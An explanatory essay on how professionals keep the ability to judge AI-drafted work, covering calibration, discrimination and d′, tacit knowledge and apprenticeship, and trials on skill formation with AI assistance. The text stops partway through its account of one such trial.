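# How professionals keep the ability to judge work that AI has drafted

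## What it means to judge AI-drafted work well

In delegated drafting, an AI system produces the first version of a piece of work and a professional reviews, edits and approves it. Lawyers work this way on memos and briefs, doctors on clinical notes, and programmers on much of their code. The professional still signs the result and is responsible for it, but spends less time writing and more time deciding whether a finished-looking text is good enough to send. Most professionals learned to judge this partly by writing such texts themselves, so delegated drafting raises the question of how people will acquire that skill in the future, as well as how good it is today. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) traces this concern to Bainbridge, who in 1983 described how automation removes the ordinary work that keeps an operator able to handle abnormal conditions.

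Suppose a patient writes to her doctor to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The clinic's software drafts a polite, clear reply that gives the usual dose and advises her to take the tablets with food. But this patient has weak kidneys and takes a blood-pressure drug that makes ibuprofen risky for her. Nobody could find the problem from the wording alone, and the doctor has perhaps half a minute to decide whether to send the reply before the next message.

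Work is genuine, or sound, when it is right on the points its reader relies on. The patient relies on the reply to tell her whether the tablets are safe for her, so the draft is faulty however well it reads. A curt, badly punctuated message telling her to avoid ibuprofen and ring the surgery would be sound. This definition ties soundness to a reader and a use, much as Gan and Gan do when they separate producing a first version from judging whether it is "correct and fit for use".

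A draft can please its readers and still be inaccurate. In many of the studies covered by *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, people judged AI answers more complete, informative or helpful than physicians' answers, and patients often liked the extra detail. Clinicians who checked the answers found few serious errors but some inaccuracies. An occasional inaccuracy in a full and friendly reply is hard for a reviewer to catch because the rest of the reply is reassuring.

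### Looking up, judging, and guessing who wrote it

People use "checking AI output" for at least three activities, and evidence about one of them often turns up in arguments about another.

One part of judging AI-drafted work is looking up checkable facts. Ravindran's *Is AI Creating Incompetent Experts?* retells the best-known legal example, in which Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with thirty years' experience, filed a brief generated by ChatGPT, and a judge discovered that all six cases it cited were fake. A careful clerk or a fairly simple program could catch this in a few minutes with a legal database.

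Even if all six cases are real, someone still has to judge whether they support the argument. The court may have been interpreting a different statute, or the helpful sentence may be a remark that the decision did not depend on. To catch such problems, a reviewer has to read the case and know what opposing counsel would do with it. This is judging soundness, and the reviewer can't look up the answer in a database. Some questions that once required judgment can now be looked up (legal databases already show whether a later court overruled a case), but a reviewer who looks everything up has still only covered what is on the page. Ravindran makes this point about novices, who risk missing what a draft has left out even where the facts are checkable.

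*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) collects studies showing that people, including experts, are bad at telling whether a machine wrote a text. This skill has little bearing on delegated drafting, where the professional already knows that AI wrote the draft. It would matter if machine-sounding prose were a good sign of errors. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 people familiar with such plans, which set out how a research project will handle its data, counted the errors in three versions of a plan and separately guessed whether a human or a language model had written each. They found 153 errors in total in the drafts by Llama, Meta's model, and 15 of the 21 recognised those drafts as machine-written. They found 48 errors in the drafts by OpenAI's GPT, which only 3 of the 21 recognised. So machine-sounding prose gave a tolerable warning of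 errors in the weaker drafts and almost none in the better ones, which professionals are more likely to be reviewing. The study measured errors by the evaluators' own counts, so the totals would omit any fault that a smooth draft hid from them.

When professionals delegate drafting to AI, the ability at issue is judging whether the work is sound, because that part depends on knowing what good work in the field looks like. Gu and colleagues observed 22 professional data analysts reviewing AI-generated analyses, according to the literature review in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026). The analysts began by asking what the tool had done, and turned to whether the result made sense once something looked off. An analyst who notices nothing off may therefore never check whether the result makes sense.

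### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between a reviewer's confidence in drafts and the share of them that prove sound. If a reviewer reads 50 AI drafts and is 90% sure that each is sound, but only 35 of them (70%) are, she is poorly calibrated, because her confidence is 20 percentage points too high.

A reviewer's poor calibration is easy to fix, but the fix is nearly useless. If 35 drafts in a batch of 50 are sound and 15 are faulty, she can be told that about 70% are sound and answer "70%" for every draft. She is then perfectly calibrated on this batch, but she can't name a single draft that deserves a second reading because she has given them all the same number. She lacks discrimination, the ability to separate faulty drafts from sound ones.

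Conversely, a reviewer can be badly calibrated and still rank drafts perfectly. A colleague might be 99% sure of every sound draft and 95% sure of every faulty one. His average confidence would be almost 98% in a batch that is only 70% sound, but anyone who had learned how he uses the scale could find all 15 faulty drafts by setting aside everything he rated below 99%. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which someone assigns 99% confidence to wrong answers but still gives ratings that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

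Real data show the same split, at least for machines judging themselves. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, then state a probability for each. The stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but the observed success rate was 10.3%. The model still tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved than to the others.

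Calibration is also an awkward measure of a professional because it changes when the AI does. Suppose the clinic installs a better model, and 45 of the next 50 drafts are sound. The reviewer who always says "90%" would then be well calibrated without having learned anything.

Good calibration cannot make up for poor discrimination between right and wrong answers. Discrimination is often measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71, a typical figure for factual questions. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model has to discard 52%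 of its valid ones. A human reviewer whose doubts were equally uninformative would similarly have to send back about half of the sound drafts to get rid of most of the faulty ones.

Outside this technical usage, "calibrated" often covers both properties. Researchers on trust in automation call trust calibrated when people's reliance tracks a system's reliability. To rely on good drafts and doubt bad ones, a person needs discrimination as well as a sensible average level of trust. The narrow meaning is more useful for measurement because the two properties need different remedies.

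### Hits, false alarms and d′

Most reviewers approve a draft or flag it, rather than stating probabilities. Psychologists measure discrimination from yes-or-no decisions like these using signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying the theory to people who oversee AI. The paper separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily someone reports an error given the same evidence.

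Two rates are needed. The hit rate is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer also flags. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who flagged everything would have a hit rate of 100%. The sensitivity index d′ (said "d-prime") combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Five percent of the area lies to the left of about −1.64, so z(0.05) is about −1.64.

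The picture behind the formula goes like this. Every draft leaves the reviewer with some impression of wrongness, faint or strong. Sound drafts vary in the impression they leave, and their impressions form a bell curve. Faulty drafts form a second bell curve, shifted towards "wrong". The reviewer sets a threshold somewhere and flags whatever lands above it. Moving the threshold down catches more faulty drafts and also more sound ones. It leaves the distance between the two curves where it was, and that distance is d′. At 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing. With a threshold midway between them, a d′ of 1 means getting about 69% of drafts right, and a d′ of 2 about 84%. (All this assumes that the curves really are bell-shaped and equally wide, which is a convenience more than a discovery.)

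Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 faulty and 100 sound drafts. Reviewer A flags 50 of the faulty drafts and 5 of the sound ones, so her d′ is 0 − (−1.64), or about 1.64. Reviewer B flags 80 of the faulty drafts and 35 of the sound ones, so his d′ is 0.84 − (−0.39), or about 1.23. B catches far more faults, mostly because he is more suspicious, but he is worse at telling faulty drafts from sound ones. If A also flagged 35 sound drafts, her d′ implies that she would catch about 90 of the faulty ones. If B flagged only 5 sound drafts, he would catch about 34 of the faulty ones.

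Plain accuracy would have missed this altogether. Each of them judges 145 of the 200 drafts correctly.

A clinic might still prefer B, because his threshold suits the job better if a missed fault can put a patient in hospital and a false alarm takes two minutes of rereading. But a manager can change a threshold with an instruction, while skill takes longer to change. Gan and Gan work through a hypothetical organisation whose automated checker has just failed and whose staff are out of practice. Allowing false alarms to rise from 5% to 20% lifts the share of errors they detect from 21.5% to 50.6%. Both pairs of numbers give a d′ of about 0.86, so detection more than doubles without the staff becoming any more skilled.

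A reviewer's d′ also reflects the conditions of the review, not only the reviewer's ability. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that bad interfaces, too little viewing time, inattention and lack of training can stop a person from picking up the relevant cues. A doctor who has half a minute per message may have a low d′ in the clinic but a respectable one at a quiet desk.

### How far confidence departs from accuracy

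The most direct measurements come from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States, most without special knowledge of the subject matter. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers also recorded the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its own answer, but did not show it to participants.

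To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands and averaged the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy across the bands. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, the error in their confidence was 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 for Google's PaLM2 on the multiple-choice questions, and 0.17 for GPT-4o on trivia. The models' own confidence was better calibrated in all three cases, with errors between 0.10 and 0.15. On the multiple-choice questions, people erred mostly by trusting the models too much.

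The discrimination results are worse. People's confidence had an AUC of 0.59 or 0.60 for all three models, against roughly 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. On the bell-curve assumptions above, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3. The models' outputs therefore contained usable warning signs that their explanations did not convey.

A good part of the overconfidence on trivia may be an artefact of how the researchers chose the questions. They spread them evenly across levels of model confidence, which meant including more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o got 85% of a 5,000-question trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a participant with a fair idea of the model's everyday accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the result for participants who judged PaLM2, however. Their calibration error was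 the largest of all, even though PaLM2's accuracy was about the same on the experimental questions (50%) as on the full set (51%).

Longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, which is discouraging for anyone who reviews long, well-argued drafts. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence ("I am not sure the answer is..."), people's AUC, a measure of that ability, rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however, because they lacked the knowledge to correct the answers they doubted. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those same questions.

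These were lay people judging short answers from models that are now several generations old. More recent studies come closer to professional work. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people with training in software requirements built small Python programs with ChatGPT and predicted how their code would do on 33 hidden tests. Participants who had not first spelled out what the program must and must not do overestimated its correctness by about 23 percentage points. Those who had to write down constraints, edge cases and forbidden behaviour produced better code and judged it more cautiously. The hidden tests covered "plausible domain rules" as well as the functions named in the task description, so some of the 23 points may reflect requirements that participants had no way of knowing would be tested. But a professional's clients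 also have expectations that nobody wrote down. On this reading, the experiment shows that people judge a draft better when they have first made explicit the standard it must meet.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this judgement on its own. They asked 86 Python programmers to each decide whether ten assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's output, were correct. The incorrect assertions were plausible. For example, one assertion about a function that lists the numbers two lists have in common failed only if the first list contained the same number twice. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, with about the same confidence in both cases, roughly 4 out of 5. Plain-English explanations did not help overall,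 and poor ones made people more confident than no explanation did.

The programmers did somewhat better than a coin toss. They caught 49% of the errors and rejected 26% of the correct assertions, whereas a coin would have rejected half of each. Pooled over everyone, the rates give a d′ of about 0.62. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some containing errors that the researchers had planted. The experts caught only 44% of the planted errors but raised false alarms on just 10% of the correct assessments, for a d′ of about 1.13. The tasks are too different to show which group judged better, but the programmers rank higher on catch rate alone, and the experts rank higher once false alarms are counted.

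Other studies provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) found that belief in AI-assisted solutions exceeded performance by 34.6 points on the hardest problem, but their final wave had 23 participants, all from one academic institute, and there was no control group. In *But it sounded confident*, lay users largely agreed about accurate medical advice from a chatbot but were much less consistent in rejecting inaccurate advice, an asymmetry similar to the one among programmers.

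Some evidence suggests that people don't simply believe AI. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.21 out of 5 and in the AI's answers at only 3.41. These ratings measure only confidence, though, and distrust can be as badly calibrated as trust. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), lay people could not reliably tell AI-generated images from real photographs, but they had some sense of when they were right. Their accuracy rose from about 30% at a low level of confidence to 82% at the highest. This result may not carry over to judging whether work is sound, which is a different task, but it suggests that the flat confidence Kaufman and colleagues found in programmers is not universal.

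There seems to be no comparable measurement for the lawyer deciding whether a real case supports an argument, or for the doctor with the ibuprofen draft. The existing measurements suggest that reviewers often miss around half of the faults and that their confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed any. The measurements do not show why, but there are at least three possible reasons, each with its own remedy. A newcomer may never have acquired an internal standard, the learned sense of what sound work in the field looks like, because AI did the work that would have taught it (failure to form). An experienced professional may have lost the standard through disuse (deskilling). Or the reviewer may still have the standard but defer to the draft instead of applying it (automation bias). Gan and Gan also distinguish reviewers who defer from those whose competence has deteriorated. The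 approved draft does not show which problem a reviewer has, but testing the reviewer without AI helps to tell them apart, because someone who merely defers should still do well.

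## How professionals learn what sound work looks like

Reviewers must acquire an internal standard before they can lose it or fail to apply it. Few professionals learn theirs from a list of rules, because the people who hold the standard cannot write most of it down. Philosophers and psychologists were studying how people learn such standards decades before language models could draft a memo. They have a good deal to say about practice and correction, but less about whether people must produce work themselves to learn to judge it.

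### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) started from the fact that a cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, or even while believing a wrong explanation. He called this kind of knowledge tacit. The cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small muscular corrections, which she notices only through their result. If she focused fully on the corrections, she would probably fall off.

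Polanyi thought that recognising something works the same way. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Similarly, medical students can learn the symptoms of each disease from a textbook, but they have to practise under a teacher to learn to apply that knowledge at the bedside.

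Psychologists call the improvement that comes from sorting many examples perceptual learning. A standard example is chick-sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex. *tacit knowledge* (2020), a blog post that takes its figures from a 1986 text by Gellatly, reports that newly qualified sorters can sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy after four to six weeks of instruction and practice. With years of further practice, they reach 1,000 to 1,400 chicks an hour with 98% accuracy. Guessing would give about 50%, so most of the gain in accuracy comes in the first weeks, and the later years mainly add speed.

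In medicine, researchers describe what an experienced diagnostician has learned as a set of illness scripts. A script is a mental summary of who tends to get a disease, what goes wrong in the body and how the signs develop. A doctor with a good script for kidney damage from painkillers expects trouble in patients with weak kidneys who take certain blood-pressure drugs. She would expect the draft reply about ibuprofen to mention kidneys and would notice that it doesn't, while a reader without the script would have no reason to look for them.

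### How a learner takes over a teacher's standard

Teachers often give students regular, accurate judgements of their work and see no improvement. Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, explained that students can use a judgement only if they partly share the standard behind it. A teacher who writes "not coherent enough" in the margin assumes that the student knows what coherence means in this kind of essay. Sadler argued that learners need three things at once: a concept of quality roughly like the teacher's, the ability to compare their own work with it while they are producing it, and a range of ways to close the gap between the two.

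It is hard to teach someone what good work looks like. Sadler found at least 50 published criteria for written composition, from accuracy to flair, and many of them overlap. Changing the vocabulary, for example, usually changes the tone. Nobody can apply 50 criteria at once, so experienced teachers keep most of them in the background, as what Sadler calls latent criteria, and apply one when something in the work violates it. A marking sheet with ten fixed criteria therefore frustrates teachers, because an essay can meet all ten and still be poor, and the teacher then has to invoke an eleventh.

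Fluent AI drafts give reviewers little reason to apply their latent criteria, the standards they use only when something in the text brings them to mind. In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, an analysis of what scholars lose and gain by delegating their writing, the economist Fourie notes that the central error in such a draft may be a premise that nothing in the text marks as uncertain. The reviewer then has to question that premise without being prompted.

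Sadler's remedy combines written descriptions of good work with several examples at each level, so that students see how differently good essays can be built. Above all, he wanted students to practise judging alongside someone who already judges well. To support this, he quoted Polanyi's remark that an apprentice "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art". He left out Polanyi's explanation that the apprentice does so by "watching the master and emulating his efforts", which appears in the fuller passage reprinted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*. The omission is small, but Sadler's students can learn a lot by assessing other students' essays, whereas Polanyi's apprentice learns by imitating the master's work.

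### When experience makes judgement reliable

A master can also pass on a bad standard. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an experienced person's intuition deserves trust. Much of Kahneman's earlier work documented errors in professional judgement, while much of Klein's examined fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory.

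On this view, people develop reliable intuition under two conditions. Their environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and they must see enough cases, with good feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions, since some could detect dangerous infections in infants before the blood tests came back positive. Stock traders don't meet the first, because stock prices already reflect any public information that could have predicted them.

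Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. He presumably felt very sure of himself, but Kahneman and Klein stress that such confidence is a poor guide, since people cannot tell whether their own intuitions come from skill.

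The nurses' case also shows that the tacit knowledge behind an internal standard can be partly written down, with enough work. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some absent from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used these cues to build a training programme for new nurses.

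### One memo from first draft to outcome

Suppose a bakery's roof leaks, the landlord ignores it, and the bakery asks its lawyers whether it can stop paying rent. A senior lawyer asks a junior to write a memo.

A junior lawyer advising a bakery on whether it can withhold rent has to decide which facts matter, which cases apply and what to advise. Cline (2026) argues in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* that writing a draft forces a junior to organise what she knows, find the gaps in it and commit to an answer while she is still uncertain. For example, she might find a case in which a tenant withheld rent and won, and write that the bakery can do the same, although that answer could be wrong. Following citations from one case to the next also gives her a mental map of how the authorities relate, which Cline calls doctrinal geography.

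The senior crosses out the junior's conclusion and writes "overstated, see clause 9". Clause 9 of the bakery's lease requires it to pay the rent without deduction, and the tenant in the winning case had no such clause. The junior learned at university that cases depend on their facts. The mark-up gives her an example of that rule, tied to a sentence she believed the day before. Her draft violated a latent criterion, which prompted the senior to state it.

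The junior then compares the two versions. Without comment, the senior moved clause 9 from page six to the opening paragraph, cut a page of legal history and added a question about whether the bakery had reported the leak in writing. By working out the reasons for these changes, the junior can learn parts of the standard that the senior might not have thought to explain. Sadler, following an earlier definition by Ramaprasad, counts information as feedback only when someone uses it to close the gap between the work and the standard. By that definition, a junior who just clicks "accept all changes" gets no feedback, even though the memo improves.

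The last lesson comes months later, when the dispute ends. Until then, the junior knows only what the senior thinks of her reasoning. Cline argues that lawyers learn how far to trust their own assessments from repeated surprises, such as losing a motion they expected to win. But this feedback is poor by Kahneman and Klein's criteria, because it arrives late and one case at a time, and a good argument can lose for reasons unrelated to the memo. If the bakery follows the senior's advice and keeps paying rent, nobody will find out how a court would have ruled on withholding it. Most of the junior's correction therefore comes from senior colleagues, and if they share a mistaken idea of what persuades a court, she will probably learn it too.

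### The argument that judging requires making

LLRX's *Before Judgment* (2026), an article about the training of young lawyers, describes the traditional order as research, then drafting, then judgement. With generative AI, a first-year lawyer can produce a polished memo before she has the instincts to evaluate it. Cline calls this a bootstrapping problem, because reviewing a legal document requires the expertise that drafting was supposed to develop. The argument has four premises:

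1. Judging whether work is sound requires an internal standard.
2. People acquire that standard by producing work and being corrected.
3. Delegated drafting removes the producing.
4. Nothing else in the workflow replaces it.

If all four claims are true, each new cohort of professionals will be worse at judging drafts than the last. The argument covers only newcomers. It extends to experienced lawyers only if they gradually lose their sense of what sound work looks like when they stop drafting.

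Reviewers need a standard to judge work against. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues argue in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) that lawyers often struggle to understand AI answers on complex or unfamiliar issues well enough to evaluate them, and that junior lawyers struggle most. A checklist can replace the standard only for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a cited case exists. For other questions, it falls short for the same reason as Sadler's ten-item marking sheets.

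The claim that people acquire the standard by producing work and being corrected is much more doubtful. The two usually happen together in an apprenticeship, and people might learn mostly from the correction. Kahneman and Klein's conditions require cases and feedback, but do not require the learner to have produced the work.

### People who judge what they do not make

Kahneman and Klein summarise a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found genuine expertise among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors and photo interpreters. Little of this work involves producing what is judged, so expert judgement does not always require experience of production.

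A trainee chick sexer can see hundreds of chicks in a morning, and each one is either male or female. Legal memos take longer to read, and it may take years to find out whether one was right, if anyone ever does. Shanteau's review also gives lawyers reason for caution, because it lists court judges among the occupations in which experienced people performed poorly. Physicians, nurses and auditors appear on both the list of good performers and the list of poor ones, because they were expert at some tasks and not at others.

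Sadler gives examples closer to professional writing. He observes that people in many fields, including art critics, are expert at appraising things they could not produce. He also quotes the eighteenth-century poet William Shenstone, who wrote that every good poet includes a critic but "the reverse will not hold". Sadler holds that students must be able to judge quality before they can improve what they make. If he is right, people rely on judgment to make good work at least as much as they rely on making things to develop judgment.

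Still, critics are weaker evidence than they seem, because there is often no independent way to check whether a critic is right about a painting. Calling a critic an "expert" may mean little more than that other critics agree. Another of Sadler's examples supports the opposing view: a student can recognise the theme of a novel once somebody has identified it, but cannot find the theme in an unfamiliar novel. A reviewer with the same limitation could confirm a fault that a colleague pointed out but would have missed it alone, and reviewers of AI drafts mostly have to find faults alone.

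The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans give the best-developed account of expertise without practice. Interactional expertise, as they call it, is the ability to talk competently about a specialism without being able to do the work. People acquire it through long immersion in conversation with specialists, as Collins did with gravitational-wave physicists. When he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, other specialists could not reliably pick out the physicist. This suggests that a junior who spent years discussing memos with good lawyers could learn much of their standard without drafting many herself. But answering questions convincingly differs from finding a hidden fault in somebody else's answer. Collins also learned from people who did the work, and a firm where nobody drafted would eventually have no such people to talk to.

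In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) think that supervising work one cannot do oneself is becoming a skill in its own right. One of them watched his eight-year-old daughter make a song in an afternoon, using ChatGPT for the lyrics and the music generator Suno for the music. They argue that she learned a real skill, telling when the lyrics failed to express what she wanted. That seems right, but she was also the final authority on what she wanted. The bakery's lawyer cannot rely on her own taste, because she has to know what a court will accept.

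### Evidence that making helps

The best-known experiment in favour of learning by making comes from basketball. *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, 2008) compared people who play the game with people who mostly watch it. The participants were ten players from Italy's professional league, five coaches, five sports journalists and ten students who did not play, according to Scientific American's *Basketball players beat sportswriters in this prediction game*. The researchers showed them film of a man shooting free throws, stopped it partway through, and asked them to predict whether the ball would go in.

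The players predicted the result of each shot earlier and more accurately than the students, and than the coaches and journalists, who had watched a comparable amount of basketball. Scientific American reports that they were nearly twice as good as the sportswriters. The players' advantage appeared before the ball left the shooter's hands, so they seem to have been reading his body. The researchers also stimulated participants' brains magnetically and measured the resulting activity in their muscles. Watching basket shots increased this activity in everyone with long experience of the game, but only the players showed activity tied to particular moments of the shot.

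Professional reviewers should not draw too much from this experiment. With only five coaches and five journalists, one unusual person could noticeably shift a group's result. The researchers did not assign anyone to a career, so people with a good eye for movement may be more likely to become professional players. The proposed mechanism is also physical. In the passage that the British Psychological Society quotes, the researchers attribute a finely tuned motor system to extensive motor practice. A lawyer reading a memo is judging a finished document, with no body movement to watch, whereas the players were predicting how a movement would end. The experiment shows that people who have watched for years can do worse than those who also play, but not whether the same is true of judging text.

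For writing, the case rests mainly on theory. Fourie reviews research on composition that distinguishes writing down what one already knows from writing that changes what one knows. He also discusses the economist Deirdre McCloskey's claim that authors discover the details of an argument, and often its flaws, only by writing it out. Fourie accepts that writing can form judgement in this way, but denies that every part of writing does. He divides scholarly writing into seven tasks and attributes much of the formative value to externalisation, making a vague idea explicit enough to inspect.

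Fourie's example is an economic historian with an archival document that the standard explanation cannot account for. If she asks a language model for a draft first, she will probably get a clear version of the standard explanation and spend her time improving it. If she first states the problem in her own words and then asks for help with the English, she still does the task that trains her judgement. On this account, the second premise is roughly true of framing a problem and mostly false of composing sentences. Fourie derives this from economic models, and he proposes measuring how much judgement a person loses by delegating a given task.

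Cline makes a stronger claim, that an associate who has written forty draft motions to dismiss has pattern recognition that no one could get from reading forty excellent examples. She offers no data, and the comparison is unfair because a senior lawyer corrected the drafts, while the reader got no correction. A fairer comparison would be with an associate who had judged forty motions of mixed quality and learned each time what she had missed.

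### What an experiment could settle

That rival suggests a test of whether people need to produce work to acquire a standard. Researchers could randomly assign new lawyers to write memos or to judge other people's, with the same number of problems, the same hours and equally detailed correction from senior lawyers. A third group could write half a page giving their own answer before judging each memo, which would test Fourie's idea that framing matters more than prose. Some weeks later, everyone would review unfamiliar memos without AI, and the researchers would compare their d′. If the groups performed equally well, correction would be enough, and lawyers wouldn't need to write memos to learn to judge them. If the writers did better than both other groups, that would be the evidence Cline needs.

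Whether people who delegate drafting to AI still produce work of their own depends on what they do before they open the tool, so it has to be observed. LLRX interviewed an associate who uses the legal AI system Harvey constantly and still reads every sentence. She clearly reviews with care, but we can't tell from that alone who framed the problem. A firm could find out by recording whether its juniors write down a provisional answer before they ask for a draft.

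Whether juniors who no longer write drafts learn to judge them some other way depends on how each firm organises its work. Delegating the writing to AI could give them more practice at judging. In Fourie's example, an author with forty hours needs seven to write each version of an argument and one to check it, so she can examine five versions. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, she can examine twenty. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the extra practice would build skill only if she found out which of her judgements were wrong. Seniors used to have to correct a junior's draft to get the memo out, and the junior learned from the corrections as a by-product. If the senior corrects an AI draft directly, the junior doesn't learn how well she reviewed it.

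Firms could deliberately replace the lost correction. A senior could mark up a junior's review, showing which faults the junior missed and which objections were mistaken. Sadler recommended that students assess one another's work, partly because it contains a wide range of faults. A collection of examples designed to show such a range could serve the same purpose. Rousse and Scapini propose apprenticeships in which novices use AI under the guidance of human mentors. A trial could compare teams with and without such arrangements, though the result would apply only to the arrangements tested.

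All these tests need memos whose faults someone has established independently of the teachers. Otherwise the researchers might measure only how closely juniors had come to agree with their seniors. It is easy to establish that a case doesn't exist or that a clause was misread, but experienced lawyers may disagree about whether an argument is weak enough to count as a fault at all.

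## What people learn when AI writes the draft

Nobody seems to have run that experiment on lawyers reviewing memos, but researchers have run many trials with a simpler design. Some people learn a task with AI and others learn it without, and then everyone takes a test without AI. If AI keeps newcomers from forming an internal standard, the people who learned with it should do worse on the test. They did worse in several trials and better in several others.

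The trials use tests with different scales, so researchers often express the differences between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If one group scores 0.4 standard deviations higher on average, its average member would score higher than about 66% of the other group.

### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

The trial closest to delegated drafting at work involved 52 software developers, most of them junior. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked them to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All the developers used Python weekly but had never used Trio. One program had to print each passing second while other functions ran, and the other had to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Everyone got a brief explanation of the concepts and had up to 35 minutes.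 Half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the complete answer on request.

They then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the developers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is about 0.74 standard deviations, which is a lot for half an hour's work. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner on average, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

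The two groups differed most on questions about diagnosing errors and least on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI became better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare results by question type, and the quiz had only 14 questions, so the estimate for each type is rough at best.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI users and found six ways of working:

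| What the developers asked the AI for | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only, which they pasted in as the answer | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Answers to a few questions, then all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeated fixing or checking of their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Explanations of concepts only | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
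| Code first, then help in understanding it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The twelve people who used the AI mainly to understand the library averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the developers who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. The people who relied on the AI to find out what was wrong with their code scored lowest, so delegating the checking may hurt learning at least as much as delegating the writing. But these groups are very small, and the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked how the library works may already have been better at learning libraries.

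In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and many continued after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings to get a clean comparison.

### Answers on demand

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials with 1,222 participants, 1,058 of whom were included in the analysis. In the first trial, people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they only had to type "answer?" to get the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The people who had used AI solved 57% of these, and the others solved 74%. The AI users also skipped more of them (20%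 against 11%), although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

A design flaw probably inflated this gap. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to exclude people who could not do fractions at all, but people with AI could pass this filter by copying its answers. The filter and an attention check removed only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group but 43 of the 163 in the comparison group, which therefore lost most of its weakest members.

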